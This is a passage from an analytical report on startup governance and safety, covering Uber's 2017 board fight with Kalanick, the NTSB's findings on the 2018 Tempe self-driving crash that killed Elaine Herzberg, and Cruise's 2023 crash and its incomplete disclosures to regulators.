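Covington's first recommendation was that the board consider giving some of Kalanick's duties to other executives. A week after Uber published that recommendation, investors asked Kalanick to resign in a letter. Gurley had persuaded four other major shareholders to support it, according to Fortune's *A Major Uber Investor Just Sued to Remove Travis Kalanick* (2017). The group held about 40% of the votes, and Kalanick resigned that evening, 20 June 2017.

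The investors' forty percent was not a majority, and only the board could dismiss Kalanick, so their power came largely from the threat of a public fight. His lawyers later said that Benchmark's partners had come to his Chicago hotel room less than two weeks after his mother's funeral and given him hours to sign a resignation letter or face a public campaign against him. Benchmark says that his promises in the letter persuaded it not to join other shareholders in a public effort to remove him.

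In that letter, Kalanick agreed to fill two of the three board seats he controlled with independent, experienced people whom all but one of the other directors had approved. Two days later he left the chief executive's board seat and appointed himself to the third seat he controlled. When Benchmark sent him an amended voting agreement to make the promise binding, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

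Benchmark sued in August, asking the Delaware Court of Chancery to cancel all three seats and remove Kalanick from the board. Kalanick called the fraud claim a "fabrication" (Fortune, *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a ‘Fabrication’*, 2017). According to CNN (2017), his lawyers argued that Benchmark had known about all the events it complained of but had not challenged the seats in the 14 months since approving them. They added that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion.

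Other shareholders were divided. *Uber Investors Vow to Intervene in Benchmark Lawsuit Against Travis Kalanick* (Meyer, 2017) reports that two investors, Shervin Pishevar and Steve Russell, sided against Benchmark. Pishevar and others had already asked Benchmark to leave the board and sell much of its stake.

On 30 August the judge declined to dismiss the case but put it on hold and sent it to private arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Kalanick Prevails in Having Benchmark Suit Arbitrated* (2017). Benchmark then agreed to drop the case once a new investment closed, so nobody ruled on whether Kalanick had deceived his investors. Meanwhile, he filled his two remaining seats without the board's approval, as IT Pro's *Uber edges closer to '$10 billion' SoftBank investment* noted.

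### What SoftBank's money changed

The new investor was SoftBank, a Japanese technology conglomerate. Its group bought about $8 billion of existing shares through a tender offer and another $1.25 billion of new shares from Uber. It paid $48.77 per new share, the same price the Saudi fund had paid, but only $32.97 per existing share, about a third less. Uber could therefore still report a valuation of about $68 billion, although the price of most of the shares in the deal implied only $48 billion.

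The deal closed on 18 January 2018 and ended the extra votes that some shares had carried. Benchmark lost its extra votes too (Newcomer, 2018, *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group*). The board would grow from 11 seats to 17, with two of the new seats going to SoftBank and four to independent directors, including a chair.

These changes took effect only if the deal closed, so the many shareholders who wanted to sell had a reason to accept them. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion, and would have sold half if SoftBank had been willing to buy that much, according to Fortune's *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018). Business Insider reported that Benchmark, which had pushed hard for the reforms, received about $900 million for 15% of its shares.

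Kalanick remained a director. Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017) reported that the board did not approve a rule barring him from returning as chief executive, but agreed unanimously to reduce his power. Kalanick therefore did not vote against the reduction, and neither did the two directors he had just used his right to appoint.

The reforms were also less complete than they looked. SoftBank had not taken its two board seats by the time Uber filed to go public in April 2019. It first needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and Bloomberg's *Two Uber Board Seats Imperiled by U.S. National Security Review* reported that it had not formally applied. Three of the independent directors couldn't join until SoftBank's did, according to Insurance Journal (2019), so Uber had 12 directors instead of 17. SoftBank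 was Uber's largest shareholder, with 16.3% of the company, but it had handed all its votes above 9.9% to a third party until the committee gave its approval, which left it with about three-fifths of its votes.

More influence for SoftBank would not necessarily have meant better oversight, because it also owned stakes in three of Uber's Asian competitors, Didi, Ola and Grab. Rajeev Misra, who ran SoftBank's technology fund, wanted Uber to concentrate on markets outside Asia, according to a source quoted by Fortune. That might have made Uber profitable sooner, but it would also have helped those competitors.

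### Founder control or growth money?

The three new seats cannot explain why the board failed to restrain Kalanick while he ran Uber, because they stayed empty until two days after he resigned as chief executive. The problems that Benchmark listed also began before the seats were created. Uber was reportedly using Greyball by 2014, the medical records affair began that December, and Levandowski mentioned the discs in March 2016. The seats later let Kalanick stay on the board after investors had forced him out of his job.

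Poor information better explains the board's failure. Benchmark said it learned about serious misconduct from lawsuits and newspapers, even though it held a fifth of the votes and one of its partners sat on the board. According to Kalanick, Benchmark knew about the misconduct when it gave him three more board seats. Benchmark had a strong financial reason not to ask awkward questions, since its investment was worth on paper more than 580 times what it had paid.

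Growth funding explains some problems that founder control does not, such as why human resources could not keep track of complaints about the same man. Uber had 159 employees at the end of 2012 and 22,263 six years later. In its prospectus, the company acknowledged that this growth had strained its management and internal controls, and that it had gone for long periods without a chief operating officer or chief financial officer. It also said that its "focus on aggressive growth" and its past failure to prioritise compliance had increased scrutiny from regulators.

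Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Uber's new managers had reason to blame the old ones. But they were admitting to something that had already happened, so their statement is more convincing than a routine warning. Without investors' money, Uber could not have kept spending billions more than it earned and would have had to grow more slowly.

Uber could have raised this much money and still maintained its controls. Covington noted that a company of Uber's size would typically have about 57 human resources staff working directly with managers. With $11 billion in the bank, Uber could easily have afforded them. Managers chose to spend the money on other things, and directors either didn't notice or didn't object.

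There is also little sign that investors pushed Kalanick to grow faster. Benchmark and Kalanick's lawyers traded accusations, but their dispute was not about such pressure, and his lawyers presented the growth as his achievement. Uber fits Pollman's account of weak oversight better than Broughman and Wansley's account of investors urging a cautious founder to take risks. It also complicates the claim that very large deals weaken boards, because Uber's investors gave up control around the time of one such deal and used another to take much of it back.

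In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Kalanick had left as chief executive nine months earlier, and the SoftBank reforms had been in force for two months.

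## Uber's self-driving unit and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own automated driving system on the car, a Volvo SUV. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and streaming a television show on her phone.

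The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's sensor data, video of Vasquez and many of the unit's records, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The technical causes of the crash are therefore well established. Uber's reasons for running its test programme the way it did are less certain, because much of the evidence about them comes from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists.

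### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres (350 feet) ahead. The software then had to classify her and predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally be to travel along the lane.

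Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly, as the NTSB's timeline shows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
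| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software needed more than one position to detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. Each time it had collected enough positions to estimate her movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the next lane, then reclassified her and started collecting positions again.

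The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and could sometimes predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported a broader fault, that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks.

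At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her would now have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and this triggered a feature called action suppression. The system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began.

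Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in experimental software. It objected to combining the delay with a rule that stopped the car from braking hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

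### How much braking would have helped

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of the SUV's maximum on that road. A car braking at that rate from 44 mph (19.7 m/s) stops in 19.7² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. The radar had detected Herzberg at almost four times that distance.

Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With both limits, the stopping distance rises to about 41 metres. The car could still have stopped in time if it had begun braking about two seconds before the impact.

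By 1.2 seconds, when the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The table estimates how fast it would have been going when it reached her if it had started braking at that moment, ignoring any mechanical delay in the brakes:

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened (a gentle slowdown for a planned turn) | 39 mph |
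| Uber's limits at the time | about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² per second | about 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |

A pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 18 mph than at 39 mph. But removing the one-second delay would have made little difference unless Uber had also let the braking force build up faster. The greater failure came earlier, when the software spent more than four seconds reclassifying someone who was walking steadily across the road.

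The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But the British group Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track and found that an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

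### An operator with nobody watching

Uber relied on the vehicle operator to catch the software's mistakes. Vasquez looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, and she looked up from the final glance about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

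The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. The road was lit, and nothing blocked the view. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing with a bicycle 637 feet away.

People are poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail, a problem known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had never been in trouble at work, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

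Uber had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators doing so by watching video from cameras inside the cars, then fired nine and retrained the other nine. But managers rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

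The unit employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe, but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The unit had no formal safety plan, and employees instead had Uber's general values to guide them, including "We have a bias for action and accountability", according to IEEE Spectrum. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash.

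Different parts of Uber also worked from different assumptions about pedestrians. Uber taught operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and used motorised dummies to simulate them. Operators told the NTSB that they often met such pedestrians. Yet the engineers had not designed the software to account for the possibility that people would cross this way.

### From two operators to one

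Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both tasks to the person behind the wheel.

Uber told the NTSB that moving from two operators to one was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected on safety grounds. One engineer later told Business Insider that recording events while driving was like looking at a phone 10% to 15% of the time. The NTSB agreed that the tablet had made recording easier, but found that the remaining operator still had more to do and nobody to notice if she stopped paying attention.

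The timing of this decision affects how to interpret it. The NTSB dates the change to September and October 2017, and Morris, citing the New York Times, dates it to October. Both are dates when the change took effect, so managers must have decided on it earlier. Dara Khosrowshahi had become Uber's chief executive in August, after investors forced out Travis Kalanick. If the unit's managers had already chosen to use one operator by then, they did not do it to impress Khosrowshahi.

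Lack of money is an unlikely reason. Business Insider's sources put the unit's spending at between $600 million and $1 billion a year. Even at $100,000 each, another 254 operators in Tempe would have cost about $25 million, roughly 4% of the lower figure. But hiring and training them would have taken time, and Uber was trying to cover more miles quickly.

### The official cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's unit had contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to the unit's inadequate safety culture.

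The National Transportation Safety Board named two other contributing factors: Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department had not adequately supervised automated vehicle testing. The state did not require companies to submit an application or safety plan if they tested with an operator in the car. IEEE Spectrum reported that an oversight committee the governor set up in 2015 had met only twice.

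By law, the NTSB does not assign legal blame. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash had been "predictable and avoidable". He thought Uber's managers had also grown complacent and removed the second operator because testing seemed to be going well. None of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns funding or deadlines, so the claim that the unit was under pressure to move fast depends on other evidence.

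### Was the unit under pressure?

In *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Wakabayashi's report drew on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed sources. According to Morris, Uber still planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018.

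The gap between the companies is probably smaller than those figures imply. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* pointed out that Google's published figures for an earlier year left out thousands of routine switches to manual control, which Google considered unrelated to safety. Uber's target, which came from the company's own documents, is still good evidence that its cars needed constant supervision.

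Such a target can also make testing more dangerous, because an operator who knows her managers want fewer interventions may wait a moment longer before taking the wheel. According to Business Insider, Uber acknowledged in a safety report after the crash that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit when he joined Uber. Its Arizona staff saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical chance to show progress, and wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). He may have needed little persuading by then. ABC15, an Arizona broadcaster that also relied on the New York Times, reported that a briefing in Pittsburgh that spring had convinced him and other executives of the project's value. Uber cancelled the April visit but told reporters that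 the cancellation was unrelated to the crash.

Business Insider's investigation later in 2018 linked the ride to limits on the car's emergency braking. It relied on seven current and former employees, most of them unnamed, and on internal emails and meeting notes. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a document asking engineers to measure "rider experience" and to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not to brake hard.

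One document may have led to the other, but this sequence does not show that it did. The engineers wrote in their email that they considered sudden manoeuvres dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber similarly told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. An employee later suggested that gentler braking would also have made the ride smoother. No email or named witness has shown that a manager ordered engineers to weaken the brakes for Khosrowshahi's benefit.

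The two motives could also have led to the same decision. Software that often mistakes shadows for obstacles will brake hard for no reason, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if another car is close behind. An engineer could sincerely recommend suppressing such braking for safety, while her manager welcomed the change because it would make the demonstration smoother. A more cautious company would have kept the car off public roads until the software could distinguish shadows from obstacles.

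Some sources blamed bonuses. A former engineer told Business Insider that rewards for reaching milestones drove "bad behaviors" in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them. Directors also stood to lose jobs that paid around $1 million a year, including bonuses and stock options, if Khosrowshahi closed the unit.

Other employees described disorganisation more than deliberate haste. One engineer said a team might not know that another team had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the test track. That account fits the mismatch between what Uber taught its operators and what it built into its software. Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, drew a different conclusion from the same investigation. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, he argued that all prototypes make dangerous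 mistakes, so the main fault lay in how Uber used its safety drivers, and the software was a secondary cause.

### Robbie Miller's warning

The best evidence that managers had been warned is an 890-word email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, sent on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. He sent it to Eric Meyhofer, the unit's head; Jon Thomason, its head of software; and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the full email that December.

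Miller wrote that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He added that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that operators were rarely fired, even for repeated infractions (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He also proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

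His figure for February is hard to reconcile with official records. The NTSB counted only 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. But that count covers only incidents in autonomous mode, and Miller may have included damage during manual driving or in Uber's garages. Uber had also fired nine operators for using their phones, which fits poorly with his complaint about weak discipline.

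Miller's main criticisms nevertheless closely match what the NTSB found 20 months later, and he made them before anyone had died. He left Uber the month he sent the email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Uber did not dispute that he sent it, and it told Corbett that an internal safety review had covered the information in the email.

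Managers could have suspended testing in a day, although five days gave them little time to reorganise the test programme. There is no sign that they considered a suspension. Miller had no power to suspend testing himself. After the crash, Uber introduced a procedure that let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

### Uber's money and outside investors

Uber had funded its self-driving unit mainly with money from Uber's investors, and at the time of the crash nobody outside Uber had invested directly in the unit. The unit therefore had no funding round to close, no valuation to beat and no tranche that depended on a launch. Any pressure from investors had to reach the unit's engineers through Uber's executives and the unit's budget.

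Some indirect pressure is plausible. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and was expected to go public, and many observers thought its future depended on replacing paid drivers with self-driving cars, according to Morris. But no document or witness has shown an Uber investor or director asking for fewer operators, gentler braking or an earlier launch. The deadlines that employees described came from the unit's own managers, who wanted to persuade the chief executive to keep funding it.

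The unit's managers were in a position like that of a startup's founders before a funding round. They had plenty of money, but one person could decide to take it all away, and a good demonstration might prevent that. This weakens the claim that venture capital in particular was the cause, since an ordinary corporate budget seems to have created the same incentive. The unit was spending at least $600 million a year and had enough money to postpone a demonstration, but its managers may not have believed they could.

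In April 2019, 13 months after the crash, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's technology fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, which gave them about 14% of it. Toyota and Denso were strategic investors, and SoftBank was already Uber's largest shareholder. The investment came too late to have influenced the decisions that led to Herzberg's death. The three investors knew about the crash at the time, although the NTSB had not yet published its final report.

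### Repairs, recommendations and the sale

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months. It could afford to keep paying more than 1,000 people during that time, which a company short of cash might not have managed.

When testing resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking could now stay on, because engineers had solved the technical problem that prevented this in less than a year. They changed Uber's radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflict between braking commands.

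Uber also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Engineers removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it could not prevent a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. Because the engineers already knew this case, the result is weak evidence of how the car would have handled an unfamiliar one. At first Uber tested only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph.

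The unit created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and made it independent of the teams developing the cars. Some pressure to impress remained. In September 2018, when Meyhofer was still in charge and testing had not yet resumed, senior managers heard at a meeting that the unit needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw.

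The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require safety reports from companies that test automated vehicles and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

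The NTSB sent these recommendations in December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. Its web page on the crash lists all six but does not show which have been carried out. Since 2021 the federal regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but this is not the review of safety plans that the NTSB wanted.

Uber had expected to finish its safety management system by 2024 but gave up the self-driving unit before then. By September 2020, it had spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving cars over five years. That month, a manager in the unit warned Khosrowshahi in writing that the car still struggled with simple routes and that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us", according to reporting by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*. In December,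 Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer. Uber received no cash, invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with about 26% of the combined company.

Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband, and a local prosecutor declined to bring charges against the company, techyes (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Nobody who had designed the braking rules, removed the second operator or received Miller's email faced criminal charges.

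## Cruise: money tied to driverless service, and the October 2023 crash

Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, Cruise, a competitor in San Francisco, had an outside investor whose payment depended on a launch. General Motors (GM) bought most of Cruise in 2016, when Cruise had about 40 engineers. Two years later GM brought in an investor that would pay $1.35 billion only when the cars were ready for customers. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and Cruise failed to tell several regulators about the dragging.

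### A payment for being ready

GM (2018) announced that SoftBank's Vision Fund had agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise at a valuation of $11.5 billion. The fund would pay $900 million at closing and $1.35 billion when the cars were "ready for commercial deployment", subject to regulatory approval. Together, the payments would give it 19.6% of Cruise. GM added $1.1 billion and expected Cruise to operate commercially on a large scale from 2019.

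GM's announcement did not define "ready", which could have meant that the cars had passed a safety test, that a regulator had issued a permit, or that passengers were paying. Cruise opened its driverless service to the public in San Francisco in early 2022, about three years after GM's target date. Hope (2022) reports in *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* that this launch triggered the second payment. Cruise did not charge for driverless rides until June 2022.

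SoftBank never made the payment, although Cruise had apparently met the condition in its contract. SoftBank gave no official reason, but Hope noted that it was struggling with debt and that its chief executive had just promised to sell assets. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion, more than twice the first tranche, and agreed to invest the missing $1.35 billion itself.

The buyout left GM with about 80% of Cruise and ended plans to take it public, according to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022). Cruise's previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, had clashed with GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, over when to go public. Barra also wanted Cruise to help GM develop driver-assistance features for ordinary cars. Ammann left in December 2021, and Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt replaced him. Vogt now said that Cruise had plenty of cash and that an IPO would be a "distraction".

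Without an IPO, Cruise employees needed another way to sell their shares. To help it compete with listed companies for engineers, Cruise offered a new form of equity with a "Recurring Liquidity Opportunity". But in early 2024, after the crash, GM offered to buy employees' shares for about $11 to $12 each, less than half the price of around $25 a few months earlier, a former employee told Fortune (Mathews, 2024).

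### Growth targets and early warnings

At the 2022 launch, GM was talking about $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade. Cruise publicly aimed for $1 billion by 2025, and a former employee told Mathews that its internal target was $150 million a year by the end of 2023. It had only 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022. Even with the 950 vehicles it recalled in November 2023, Cruise would have needed about $430 per vehicle per day to make $150 million a year. It could not come close to that target without many more cars and permission to charge for more rides.

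By autumn 2023 Cruise was offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and preparing to enter Nashville, Japan and Dubai. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission had recently approved paid rides. That decision expanded the limited paid service that had begun in June 2022.

San Francisco officials complained repeatedly that driverless Cruise cars broke down and blocked traffic, got in the way of public transport, or signalled in one direction and moved in another. But the head of the city's transport agency also made inaccurate statements on a podcast about the data robotaxi companies shared with regulators, and the podcast later issued a correction. Residents slashed tyres and threw rocks at windshields.

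Mathews interviewed 11 former employees and contractors, who disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said staff had warned that the cars were not ready, and that Cruise's incident database showed too many "unwanted public interactions". The same person recalled that the cars could not detect objects close to the ground, and that colleagues joked about a car running over the mayor's cat. Another said Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before the 2022 launch, and had reduced or stopped the fleet over small problems.

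These accounts may describe different periods. Former employees told Mathews that Vogt became much more focused on growth in 2023, and one said Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". But they all spoke after the crash, when it is easy to remember warnings and forget the times when nothing went wrong.

### The crash

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise filed both reports with the utilities commission in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

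At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street side by side on a green light. A woman ahead of them was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

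Cruise's software had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan. It had checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not what would happen if they hit each other. The woman landed in front of the car 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her. It started about half a second later and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

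A human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed where they were, but the Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on.

After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over to the side of the road. The choice depended partly on the location of the impact, which the software inferred from where it had last tracked the other person or object. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

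The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The wheel was spinning against her leg, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the two reports. If the software had not registered a fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. Unlike the worst software errors in the Tempe crash, the clearest one in San Francisco came after the impact.

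### What Cruise told officials

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories had not mentioned the Nissan, and Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting them. At 12:53 am, the company issued a statement explaining the Nissan's role. A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood showing that the Cruise car had moved, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any other employee knew about the dragging that night.

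A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, used other data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 am he told colleagues in a group chat that the car had driven on after stopping, and confirmed that he believed the woman had been underneath it. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where this was discussed.

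At 6:45 Vogt and other senior leaders decided not to change the public statement or show reporters the full video. Communications staff kept telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team now knew this was misleading.

Cruise planned to treat regulators differently. Its staff would play them the full video and answer questions. While they prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and Wood prepared an answer about it. But Wood was playing the video from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection. The day's contacts with officials went as follows:

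| Time on 3 October | Officials | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 am | Mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection problems | None |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | Froze or went blank; officials did not see all of it clearly | None |
| 11:30 am | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Disputed: several Cruise employees recalled the full video, but the DMV said it ended at the first stop | None |
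| About 12:30 pm | Utilities commission, by phone | None; Cruise's employee recalled offering it, but the commission's analyst did not | None |
| 3:30 pm | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, without problems | Officials noticed the movement and asked about it |

The DMV meeting also mattered to Cruise because the department's director had already planned to visit that day to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. That morning, Cruise's head of government affairs sent him a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. After the meeting, the deputy general counsel and a colleague exchanged messages. One of them described it as a "bigger concern" that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's movement, but nobody called the regulators back to explain.

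At 12:40 pm, engineers and safety staff asked senior leaders whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it could fix the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused because they thought the fleet's overall safety record did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. They closed the emergency response that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash.

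Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm. An hour later it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging, although the rules called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel, who knew about it, was among those who approved the draft. On the tenth day the paralegal filed a second report, which no lawyer had reviewed, stating that there were no updates.

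The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a San Francisco politician about it. The DMV received its own copy of the full video a week later, and on 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it doubted that the cars could respond safely to pedestrians and because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned of from another government agency.

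### The lawyers' findings and the later admission

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October and that more than 100 employees had heard about it before the briefings. Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Cruise should have told them about the dragging anyway.

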